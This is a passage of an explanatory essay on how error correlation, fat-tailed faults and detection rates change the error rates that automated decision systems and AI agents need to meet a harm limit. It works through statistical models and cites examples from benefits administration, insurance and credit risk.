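# How error correlation and detectability change the reliability that automated work needs

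## Why is an average error rate not enough?

An automated system that decides cases, for instance by paying benefits or screening insurance claims, gets some of them wrong. Its error rate, written p, is the long-run share of cases it gets wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes average success rates (1 − p) as the dominant way of evaluating AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The error rate determines how many errors to expect over a long period, but not whether they happen one at a time or all at once, or whether anyone notices them.

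Two imaginary systems each decide a million cases a year with an average error rate of 0.1%. The scattered system makes about 1,000 errors every year, spread among unrelated cases. The clustered system makes no errors in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining year.

Both systems handle a volume of one million cases a year with three nines of reliability, which means that 99.9% of their decisions are correct. Each further nine cuts errors by a factor of ten, so a system with five nines would make ten errors a year at this volume. A harm limit sets a maximum number of wrong cases and a small permitted probability of exceeding it. For example, it might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 5,000 wrong cases in a year. The scattered system easily meets this limit because its yearly total is almost always between 900 and 1,100. The clustered system has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding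 5,000 in a year, ten times the permitted probability. The required error rate, which is the highest error rate at which a system still meets the harm limit, therefore differs between the two.

The scattered and clustered systems differ in error correlation, written ρ. If each case is scored 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right, ρ is the correlation between the scores of two cases. It is 0 when an error in one case does not change the chance of an error in the other, and 1 when the two are always right or wrong together. In the scattered system, finding one error leaves the chance of an error in another case at one in 1,000. In the clustered system, one error means that the bad year has come, so the chance of an error in another case rises to one in ten, yet ρ is only about 0.1. Such a cluster usually comes from a shared fault, a single cause that makes many cases wrong together,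 such as a bad software update or a wrongly coded rule.

A separate quantity, the detection probability d, is the chance that a check catches an error before it does harm. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the scattered system's 1,000 errors each year, the other 100 go undetected and take effect.

### When the average is enough

Over 100 typical years with a million cases each, the scattered system makes about 1,000 errors every year, while the clustered system makes 100,000 in one year and none in the other 99. Both average about 1,000 errors a year. This follows from linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the things summed depend on one another. For n cases with error rate p, the expected number of errors is therefore np, whatever the correlation.

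Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought a single number like this was "not a big enough concept" for risk. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. The clustered system has two scenarios: a clean year, with probability 0.99 and no errors, and a bad year, with probability 0.01 and 100,000 errors. Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results gives the expected damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a teaching text, also sets out this measure, but warns that it gives no insight into the size of the probabilities and consequences behind it. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the whole curve, which shows the probability of at least each level of damage. A harm limit is then a point that the curve must stay below.

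The difference between the two systems does not necessarily make one worse. Someone picked at random from the people whose cases they decide has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong decision under either, and being wronged along with 99,999 others does not seem worse in itself than being wronged alone. The average is all that matters if two conditions hold. First, harm must grow in proportion to the number of errors, so that the last error of a bad year does as much damage as the first. Second, the decision-maker must be indifferent to how widely the number of errors varies, and so be as willing to accept a 1% chance of 100,000 errors as a certain 1,000. A large retailer that refunds $5 for each misdirected parcel comes close to meeting both conditions, because it could easily absorb either the $5,000 a year that the scattered system would cost or the $500,000 that the clustered one would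 cost about once a century.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has set a limit on the risk of large accidents at major industrial sites, but it has also preferred an average measure of harm. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria for such accidents on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Its later advice to inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* ("as low as reasonably practicable" and the regulations on major accident hazards), noted that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and preferred expected loss of life as the measure. That guidance, since withdrawn, still took the boundary of its worst risk band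 from the 50-death criterion, and it listed public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator among the effects of a large accident. If a bad year is worse than its share of the average, the reason must lie in what happens after the errors, so effects like these seem the right place to look.

### Why harm can outgrow the number of errors

The harm errors do depends partly on how quickly they can be corrected. Suppose an appeals office can correct 2,000 cases a year. It can handle the scattered system's 1,000 errors a year as they come. The clustered system's bad year leaves it with 100,000 errors, which take 50 years to clear, even though the average inflow over a century is only half the office's capacity. A typical victim waits 25 years, and the harm of a payment delayed that long is different from that of a month's delay.

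Real appeal systems have little spare capacity. In fiscal year 2016, Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, processed more than 1.2 billion claims and denied over 119 million of them, according to the US health department's *Medicare appeals backlog*. Only 2.9% of the denials were appealed, but that amounted to 3.5 million cases. The law gave judges 90 days to decide, but the average wait was slightly more than two years, chief judge Nancy Griswold told KFF Health News (*Medicare’s Efforts To Curb Backlog Of Appeals Not Sufficient, GAO Reports*). An appeal doesn't prove there was an error, and the health department attributed the surge partly to stricter checks on payments. The queue still formed, because cases arrived faster than judges could hear them.

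Clustered errors can also exhaust the money available for compensation. Suppose each wrong case costs $1,000 in compensation and the firm that runs the system has $20 million. The scattered system costs it $1 million a year, an ordinary business expense. The clustered system's bad year brings claims of $100 million, so the firm fails and four-fifths of the claims go unpaid. Because the firm can lose no more than it has, its own expected cost from the clustered system is only 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year. An owner who looked only at that figure would choose the clustered system, even though it is worse for everybody else. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023), a law article on rare and very large harms from widely used AI, argues more generally that AI developers do not bear the cost of diffuse harms to society and so have limited incentive to guard against them.

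Insurance would normally cover the remaining losses, but it relies on them not happening together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure at a shared supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Some insurers want to avoid AI risks altogether. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* says that WR Berkley reportedly proposed to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI. A report that Kalinich co-wrote puts the direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion, though Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. These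 judgements come from people who price and sell insurance, and no loss of that kind has yet tested them.

The effect of errors on trust is harder to measure. Users can get used to one wrong decision in 1,000, but a year in which one in ten is wrong may lead them to abandon the system and lose its correct decisions too. Something like this happened in December 2022, when Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned all answers written by ChatGPT. According to Kolt, the answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and the site could not check them one by one. The moderators cited the low average rate of correct answers as one reason for the ban, but the site would not have needed to ban the correct answers if it could have told them apart from the wrong ones.

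Undetected errors also accumulate from year to year. The UK's Department for Work & Pensions underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners over many years, by more than £1 billion in total or roughly £7,500 each, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021). The National Audit Office found that pensioners, outside experts and journalists had raised the problem, and that the department began to explore it only in April 2020. By the time of the investigation, about 40,000 of those affected had died. The department had caught individual mistakes before, but the auditors criticised it for failing to assess whether those mistakes had a systemic cause (quoted in Holyrood's *DWP underpays 134,000 pensioners, report finds*).

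Unseen errors also make the measured average too low, because an error rate that officials compile from complaints and audits leaves them out. Rare clusters can do the same even when every error is visible. The clustered system has a 90% chance of making no mistakes in its first ten years, and anyone who judged it on that record would put its error rate at zero.

### One system in place of a thousand workers

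Automation can change the spread of errors without changing accuracy. Suppose 1,000 clerks each decide 1,000 cases a year. Each clerk has a 1% chance per year of misreading a rule and getting 100 of those cases wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The average error rate is 0.1%. If the clerks misread rules independently, about ten do so in a typical year, causing about 1,000 errors in total. In more than 99 years out of 100, the total stays between 300 and 1,900.

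Suppose one system replaces them, with the same 1% chance per year of misreading the rule. If it misreads the rule, it does so for all million cases and gets 100,000 wrong, just like the clustered system. The average error rate is the same as before, but the errors now depend on one reading of the rule instead of a thousand separate ones.

The clerks in this example are unrealistic because they never share a mistake. Real clerks work from the same manual and often attend the same training. The pension underpayments were human errors, and the National Audit Office called some level of them almost inevitable given complex rules and a great deal of manual review, which were common to the whole operation. The 94,000 affected pensioners who were still alive made up about 0.9% of those drawing the pre-2016 basic pension, and they had characteristics in common, such as an incomplete national insurance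 record. A fair comparison therefore has to account for correlation among human errors as well as among machine errors. There is some reason to expect machine errors to be more correlated when every decision comes from copies of one model, since clerks at least differ in experience and in how they read an ambiguous sentence, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

### The argument for more nines

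A common response is that high-stakes work needs a much lower error rate. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling the problem a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work again. He loosely estimates that his team got through two or three nines in five years. He thinks production software needs the same patience as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

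Long tasks require even higher reliability at each step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) shows that if each of 100 steps succeeds independently with probability 99%, the whole task succeeds only 36.6% of the time, and at 95% per step it almost never does. Clustered errors, which are harmful across a million separate tasks, make a single long task more likely to succeed. If the 100 steps always succeeded or failed together, the task would succeed 99% of the time at the same error rate per step.

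The gap between human and machine reliability depends on what counts as an error. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the US rate of about one traffic death per 100 million miles. It assumes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. Good deep-learning models of the time had three to five nines. The post presents this as a rough estimate, and several commenters objected that it gives the driver too much credit. Most wrong driving decisions leave time for another decision to correct them, and road and vehicle designers have spent a century making mistakes survivable. The objection seems right to me only in that it changes what the ten nines measure.

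The ten nines describe a driver together with the chances to recover from errors. If a driver makes one error in every 10,000 decisions, and all but one in a million of those errors are corrected in time, the result is the same ten nines.

Current AI agents are well short of such figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates even leading agents as too unreliable for many uses. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their two benchmarks had 165 and 26 tasks, far too few to tell 99.9% reliability from 99.99%, so the study is better evidence of how agents fail than of exactly how often. They point out that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same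 rate. They also keep safety violations out of their overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They note that aviation has a separate target for catastrophic errors: one per billion flight hours.

An agent that always fails on one type of case is easier to supervise than one that fails unpredictably, because people can learn not to give it those cases. Until they learn this, though, it gets every such case wrong, which means many errors at high volume.

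An extra nine can therefore improve reliability a lot or very little. Suppose engineers give the clustered system a fourth nine, which cuts its expected errors from 1,000 a year to 100. If they do this by shrinking the bad year to 10,000 errors, the system still exceeds the limit of 5,000 one year in 100, as often as before. If they instead make the bad year ten times rarer, the system exceeds the limit one year in 1,000, which just meets the requirement, though a bad year still brings as many errors as before. The scattered system met the same requirement with three nines.

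## How does correlation change the total harm?

Correlation between errors doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it increases the spread of possible totals around that number. The variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between the total and its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because its unit is errors.

### The variance of the total

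The total number of errors in N cases is the sum of their 0/1 scores. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances of its terms, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of terms. A score that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so if every pair of scores has correlation ρ, every pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). There are N scores and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, which gives:

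Variance of the total = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The same formula appears in Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, and in Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, where the "errors" are loans that default. For a system that decides a million cases a year with an error rate of 0.001, the standard deviation rises steeply with the correlation:

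| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,160 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be very hard to notice by comparing cases. If one case is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is p + (1 − p)ρ, which here is about 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. But a million cases form about 500 billion pairs, and the small covariance of each pair adds up. At this volume, a correlation of one in a million is enough to double the variance.

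Higher volume does not remove the variation caused by correlation either. Dividing the total by N gives the year's error rate, whose variance is p(1 − p)[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays at ρ. Increasing N from one million to ten million cuts the standard deviation from 3.2% of the expected total to 1% if errors are independent, but leaves it at about 100% if ρ = 0.001.

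Insurers rely on the first term. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies their methods to software subscriptions with a usage cap, where the seller bears uncertain costs for each customer. If customers' costs are independent, the relative spread of the seller's total cost falls with the square root of the number of customers. Gomes notes that independence can fail, for example when a drop in a model's quality makes every customer's tasks use more computation at once.

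The second term also limits what adding more models can achieve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade that a simple pricing rule did not explain. Averaging this part over any number of such models would still have left about half of a single model's variance. The study measured the sizes of simulated trades by different models, so the result illustrates the formula but does not provide a value of ρ for wrong decisions by one system.

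Real correlations differ from pair to pair. If all cases have the same error rate, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over all pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent clerks, the correlation between errors is about 0.1 for two cases handled by the same clerk and zero for cases handled by different clerks. Only about one pair in 1,000 belongs to the same clerk, so the average correlation is about 0.0001 and the standard deviation is about 315 errors. When one system replaces all the clerks, the correlation of 0.1 applies to every pair, and the standard deviation rises to nearly 10,000 errors.

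Negative correlation can make the yearly total only slightly more predictable. Kadane (2014) proves in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* that the common correlation of m scores cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1), which for a million cases is about minus one in a million. At that value the total would be exactly 1,000 every year, whereas with independent errors it would have a standard deviation of 32.

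### An error rate that varies from year to year

The chance of exceeding a harm limit depends on the whole distribution of totals, so the variance alone does not determine it. In one common model, each year's error rate is drawn at random, and every case that year is then wrong with that probability, independently of the others. The cases are correlated only because they share the year's rate.

If the yearly rate follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, the total follows a beta-binomial distribution. Kadane traces the beta-binomial to a 1948 paper by Skellam. Hisakado and colleagues mention its use in studies of toxic substances, where researchers counted the affected foetuses in each litter and found that models assuming independent outcomes fitted poorly. Foetuses in a litter share a mother, roughly as a year's cases share a software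 version.

The beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b. The long-run error rate is p = a/(a + b), and the error correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). An error rate of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.001 therefore require a + b = 999, which makes a almost exactly 1 and b about 998. When a is 1 and b is large, the beta distribution is very close to an exponential distribution, in which the probability falls steadily as the value rises. The chance of more than t errors in a year is then about e^(−t/1,000).

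With correlated errors, half of all years have fewer than about 690 errors, and one year in 20 has more than 3,000. One year in 1,000 has more than about 6,900 (the 99.9th percentile), because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. With independent errors, the 99.9th percentile is about 1,100, which the correlated system exceeds one year in three.

With the same error rate and a correlation of 0.01, about 40% of years have no errors, while the 99.9th percentile is about 33,500 errors in a year.

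A varying error rate is a fairly general assumption. De Finetti's theorem, which Kadane cites, as do Hisakado and colleagues, covers any endless sequence of right-or-wrong outcomes whose probabilities do not depend on the order of the cases. Every such sequence behaves as if someone first drew an error rate at random and then decided each case independently at that rate. The choice of a beta distribution needs more justification, because other distributions of yearly rates can have the same p and ρ.

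### Three answers to one harm limit

Suppose the harm limit allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 1,100 errors in a year. If errors are independent, the required error rate is about 0.001, or three nines of reliability. The correlated system's 99.9th percentile is 6,900 errors, so it has to improve. How much depends on how the correlation changes as the error rate falls.

If every year improves by the same factor, the distribution of totals keeps its exponential shape, and its 99.9th percentile remains 6.9 times its average. To bring that percentile down to 1,100, the average has to fall to about 159 errors, which requires an error rate of 0.00016. The correlation also falls to about 0.00016.

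If ρ instead stays at 0.001, a + b stays at 999, and a lower error rate means a smaller a. For very small a, the chance of more than 1,100 errors is about 0.19 times a, so a has to be about 0.0053. The required error rate is therefore about 5.3 errors in a million cases. This is about 30 times stricter than the rate required with a constant shape and nearly 190 times stricter than the rate required for independent errors.

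The correlation controls how many errors occur together. By the formula for pairs, a randomly chosen wrong case has, on average, about N(p + ρ) other wrong cases in the same year. If ρ stays at 0.001, that number can't fall below about 1,000, however rare errors become. At an error rate of 0.0000053, 96% of years have no errors, but a wrong case still has about 1,000 others in its year on average, so the clusters have become rarer without becoming much smaller. If the shape stays constant instead, the clusters shrink, and a wrong case has only about 320 others in its year on average.

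A limit of 1,100 is about the size of those clusters, which is why the two assumptions give such different answers. A looser limit of 5,000 brings the answers closer together:

| Assumption | Required error rate, limit of 1,100 | Required error rate, limit of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.001 | 0.0048 |
| Beta-binomial, same shape as errors fall | 0.00016 | 0.0007 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ stays at 0.001 | 0.0000053 | 0.0004 |

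With the looser limit, the two beta-binomial answers differ by less than a factor of two. A single cluster of ordinary size no longer exceeds the limit, so engineers gain something from making clusters either smaller or rarer.

Which assumption is better depends on how developers reduce errors. Better training of the whole model might reduce the error rate in good and bad years alike. But when developers fix known bugs one at a time, each remaining bug still affects as many cases as before, so a constant ρ seems more realistic. It is also the more cautious assumption.

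### A fault that spoils many cases at once

In the beta-binomial model, years range smoothly from good to bad. A bad update is more abrupt, and a simpler model describes it better. Each year, a shared fault occurs with probability q. If it occurs, it makes a fraction f of that year's cases wrong; otherwise there are no errors. The long-run error rate is p = qf.

Both of two given cases are wrong with probability qf². Subtracting p² gives their covariance, q(1 − q)f², and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the correlation:

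ρ = f(1 − q)/(1 − qf)

With q = 0.01 and f = 0.1, the error rate is 0.001 and ρ is 0.099, as in the clustered system. When faults are rare, ρ is almost equal to f, so it measures how far a fault reaches and depends very little on how often faults occur.

If a fault spoils more cases than the harm limit allows, the system meets the limit only if the fault's yearly probability, q, is no higher than the permitted probability. For example, if errors may exceed 1,100 in at most one year in 1,000, a fault that spoils 100,000 cases may occur in at most one year in 1,000. The same is true of a fault that spoils 10,000, because both exceed 1,100.

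The model can include scattered errors as a constant background rate. Suppose a system has a background rate of 0.00099 and a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a fault that spoils a tenth of its cases. Its overall error rate is about 0.00104, and it meets the limit. A second system has no scattered errors but has a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a fault that spoils 1% of its cases. Its overall error rate is 0.00002, about 50 times lower, yet it breaks the limit twice as often as permitted. The limit constrains q tightly but barely constrains p, except that the background rate must stay below about 0.001.

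The permitted probability also applies to all kinds of fault combined. If ten unrelated, equally likely faults could each break the limit, each may occur only about once in 10,000 years. Alternatively, engineers can limit how many cases any one fault can affect. If no combination of faults and scattered errors can produce more than 1,100 errors in a year, the limit holds however often faults occur.

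Ordinary quality work can raise the correlation between errors. Suppose the clustered system also has a background error rate of 0.0005, which makes its overall error rate about 0.0015 and its correlation ρ about 0.066. Removing all the background errors cuts the error rate by a third and raises ρ to 0.099, but doesn't change the chance of a bad year. A lower ρ therefore doesn't prove that a system is safer, since adding scattered errors would also lower it.

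### How little p and ρ settle

Even when both the error rate and the correlation are known exactly, the bad years remain surprisingly open. Each pattern in the following table has an error rate of 0.001 and an error correlation of about 0.001, with a million cases a year:

| Pattern of yearly totals | Level reached about one year in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| About 999 errors in almost every year, but all million cases wrong once in a million years | 1,100 |
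| No errors or about 2,000, with equal probability | 2,100 |
| Beta-binomial | 6,900 |
| About 970 errors in most years, but 32,600 one year in 1,000 | 32,600 |

The first pattern is Hisakado and colleagues' "Binomial plus" model: independent errors, plus a small chance that everything fails. At the one-in-1,000 level it looks like a system with no correlation, because all of its correlation comes from an event much rarer than 1 in 1,000. The last pattern has the highest total harm possible at that level for its mean and standard deviation, according to Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the mean and variance.

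Banks have long had this problem with loans. Babbs and Johnson took a portfolio of 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 0.0766 between defaults. They compared three models then in wide use, in which joint defaults come from one shared economic factor. The models gave similar chances of 100 or more defaults, from 13% to 15%. For 750 or more, the chances ranged from 0.0004% to 0.0029%, a sevenfold difference, and the largest chance possible with the same default rate and correlation was 0.7%. Babbs and Johnson concluded that estimates of extreme losses depend much more on the assumed distribution than one might expect from the inputs.

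They obtained that largest chance from a distribution with only two possible default rates, one low and one high. They called such a distribution pathological as a description of an economy, which moves through many intermediate conditions. Software can fit it much better, because a benefits system either has the wrong threshold in its code or does not. This makes the two-rate distribution a natural starting point for modelling automated decisions.

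Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, found that small changes in how a model describes dependence can greatly change the tail of the loss distribution. They considered this worrying because good data on credit losses are scarce. Operators of AI systems are in a worse position because, as Gomes notes, there are no historical loss data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate directly how often extreme losses coincide.

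### Wide spread and fat tails

The models so far can all produce very bad years, but none is fat-tailed in the strict sense. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of exceeding a size falls like a power of that size, so that doubling the size always divides the probability by the same factor. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.001, doubling the total from 6,900 to 13,800 cuts the probability of exceeding it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, and the next doubling cuts it by a much larger factor. In the shared-fault model with a fixed f, the total can exceed the one bad outcome only by a few scattered errors.

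A fat tail appears if the sizes of faults follow a power law. Imagine a system with one fault every year that spoils at least 100 cases, where the chance of spoiling more than s cases is 100/s. Because there are only a million cases, the power law has to stop there, and a fault that would have been larger spoils all of them. The expected total is 100 × (1 + ln 10,000), or about 1,020 errors a year, so the average error rate is again about 0.001:

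| Level exceeded or reached one year in | Independent errors | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.001 | Power-law faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,040 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,070 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 6,900 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,120 | 9,200 | 1,000,000 |

With power-law faults, a bad year that is ten times rarer has ten times as many errors. In the beta-binomial model, it has only about 2,300 more. Most years of the power-law system have fewer errors than its average, and the worst 1% of years account for about 55% of all errors in the long run, compared with about 6% in the beta-binomial model. The power-law system's long-run error rate therefore depends mostly on years that few operators will have seen.

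The power-law system needs a much lower error rate to keep the chance of more than 1,100 errors in a year to 1 in 1,000. If faults stay the same size but become rarer, there can be only about one every 90 years, an error rate of 0.000011. If there is still one fault a year but every fault shrinks by the same factor, the error rate can be 0.000016. These two rates are much closer together than the two beta-binomial rates because, under this power law, making faults ten times smaller lowers the chance of a large total exactly as much as making them ten times rarer. The remaining difference comes from the cap on fault size at a million cases.

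The result depends heavily on the exponent. In this example, the probability of exceeding a given number of errors is inversely proportional to that number. If it were inversely proportional to the square of that number and the average stayed at 1,000 errors, the one-in-1,000 level would be about 15,800 errors instead of 100,000.

Estimating the exponent for an AI system is difficult. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting from a known distribution for an older technology, such as the performance of conventional warehouse robots, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. The size of that failure is drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail when its shape parameter is positive. Experts would choose the probability and the shape parameter, then revise them as incidents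 accumulate. Gomes also describes this distribution as standard for modelling catastrophes. Neither paper has data showing that the faults of AI systems follow a power law, so the fat tail is better treated as a case for testing a harm limit than as an established fact.

### When correlation helps

Correlation increases harm when the harm comes from many cases going wrong in the same year. It helps in a long task where every step must succeed, such as the earlier one with 100 steps and a 1% error rate per step. The expected number of wrong steps per attempt is one whatever the correlation, but independent errors spoil most attempts, while perfectly correlated errors all fall in 1% of them.

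The beta-binomial model fills in the range between these extremes. Hisakado and colleagues give a formula from which the chance of an error-free chain follows one step at a time. After j correct steps, the chance that the next one is correct is [(1 − p)(1 − ρ) + jρ]/[1 + (j − 1)ρ], which rises with j because each success is evidence that this attempt has a low error rate. Multiplying the chances for all 100 steps gives:

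| Error correlation between steps | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 99% |

For a 90% chance of finishing the task, the error rate per step can be at most about 0.001 if steps are independent, 0.0046 if their correlation is 0.1, and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Multiplying step accuracies together can therefore greatly underestimate reliability on long tasks. By contrast, correlation reduces the usefulness of redundant checks, where one success is enough to stop an error.

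An operator with many long tasks has to consider both the correlation between steps within a task and the correlation between tasks. Suppose it runs 10,000 tasks a year with 100 steps each, and 1% of steps are wrong on average. If all steps are independent, about 6,340 tasks fail every year. If the steps within each task are either all right or all wrong, but the tasks are independent of each other, only about 100 fail. If the tasks also all succeed or fail together, the average is still 100 failures a year, but all 10,000 fail in one year out of 100.

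## How do undetected errors tighten the requirement?

An error that someone corrects in time does little harm. If a system has error rate p and a check catches each error with probability d, the rate of undetected errors is p(1 − d). Suppose an operator can tolerate ten undetected errors per million cases. The system's error rate can then be as high as 0.001 if the check catches 99% of errors, but only 0.00002 if it catches half, a limit 50 times stricter.

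A check that catches a fraction d of errors relaxes the required error rate by a factor of 1/(1 − d). Catching 90% of errors relaxes it by a factor of 10 (one nine of reliability) and catching 99% by a factor of 100 (two nines), but catching 30% relaxes it by a factor of only 1.4.

Detecting an error helps only if someone corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI review of payments in SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of those. This process corrects only 64% of detectable errors, so d is at most 0.64.

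Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed 39.2% human review and the second 29.6%. One plausible explanation is that the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

When errors are correlated, it also matters whether a check misses them independently or all together. The clustered system makes 100,000 errors in one year out of 100 and none in the others. Suppose a check catches 90% of them on average, and the harm limit allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 5,000 undetected errors in a year. If the check catches each error independently, about 10,000 go undetected in a bad year, so the system exceeds 5,000 one year in 100, ten times as often as the limit allows.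 If the check instead has a 90% chance of recognising the fault and stopping every error, all 100,000 get through one year in 1,000, which just meets the limit. Both checks miss an average of 100 errors a year.

### Errors that a checker cannot see

Some errors may be invisible to a check however often it runs. If a share s of errors is invisible and the check catches the rest with probability d, the rate of undetected errors is:

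p[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

This never falls below ps, even if the check catches every visible error. A small blind spot makes little difference to a poor check but wastes most of the value of a good one, as the required error rates for ten undetected errors per million cases show:

| Share of visible errors caught | Required error rate, no blind spot | Required error rate, 5% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
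| 50% | 0.00002 | 0.000019 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.00017 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Omissions often go undetected. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal drafting, points out that a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the AI invented it, but nothing in a draft shows that the AI missed a precedent. The lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. AI reviewers also struggle to detect omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI tool missed were all omissions.

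A blind spot depends on the checker as well as the error. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models that check clinical notes overlook omissions in particular. In contrast, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They caught only a quarter to a third of either, so their problem was a low d rather than a large s.

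One remedy is to examine some cases that the main check has passed. In the SNAP simulation, suppose the AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%. If officials review only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that reach the payment-accuracy target falls from 21 to 17. If they also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the number falls only from 27 to 25.

### How many wrong cases pass before an audit finds a fault?

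Suppose a system decides V cases a day and auditors examine m of them, chosen at random. An auditor who sees a wrong case recognises the error with probability r. A shared fault then starts to make a fraction f of all cases wrong.

Each audit then has a probability fr of catching the fault, so the first catch takes 1/(fr) audits on average, or 1/(mfr) days. The system makes fV errors a day, which gives the expected number of wrong cases up to the first catch:

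fV × 1/(mfr) = V/(mr)

The fraction f cancels out, so if V is 100,000, m is 100 and auditors recognise every error they see, the expected number of wrong cases before the first catch is 1,000 whether the fault affects one case in ten or one in 10,000. A rarer fault produces errors more slowly, but auditors take proportionally longer to come across one. The first catch takes about a tenth of a day if one case in ten is wrong and 100 days if one in 10,000 is, so people affected by the rarer fault wait much longer for a correction.

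The number of wrong cases before the first catch varies widely around its average, in nearly the same exponential pattern as the yearly totals in the beta-binomial example. One fault in 20 produces more than 3,000 wrong cases, and one in 1,000 produces more than 6,900. If one such fault occurs each year, keeping the chance of more than 5,000 wrong cases to 1 in 1,000 takes about 140 audits a day. Lowering the limit to 1,100 wrong cases raises the requirement to about 630 audits a day.

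Auditors may also never find a small fault. If it affects only 200 cases before it disappears, auditors who check 100 cases a day have an 18% chance of catching at least one of them.

The first catch rarely stops the system, because a single wrong case looks like an isolated slip. Suppose managers act only after auditors have found k similar errors, and then take L days to switch the system off. The expected number of wrong cases becomes:

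kV/(mr) + fVL

The second term does depend on how common the fault is. With three similar errors needed and five days to stop, the example gives:

| Share of cases the fault makes wrong | Time to the third catch | Wrong cases up to the third catch | Wrong cases while stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 3 days | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 3,000 | 500 |
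| 0.01% | 300 days | 3,000 | 50 |

When a fault is widespread, a quicker way to switch the system off prevents far more harm than extra audits do. Extra audits matter more when the fault is rare, and the two matter equally when it affects 0.6% of cases.

Recognising a pattern is harder when the system also makes unrelated errors. At a background error rate of 0.001, the same auditors find about three wrong cases a month even when there is no shared fault. Someone therefore has to compare the causes of the errors as well as count them, which the British pensions department failed to do.

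### Dormant failures in safety engineering

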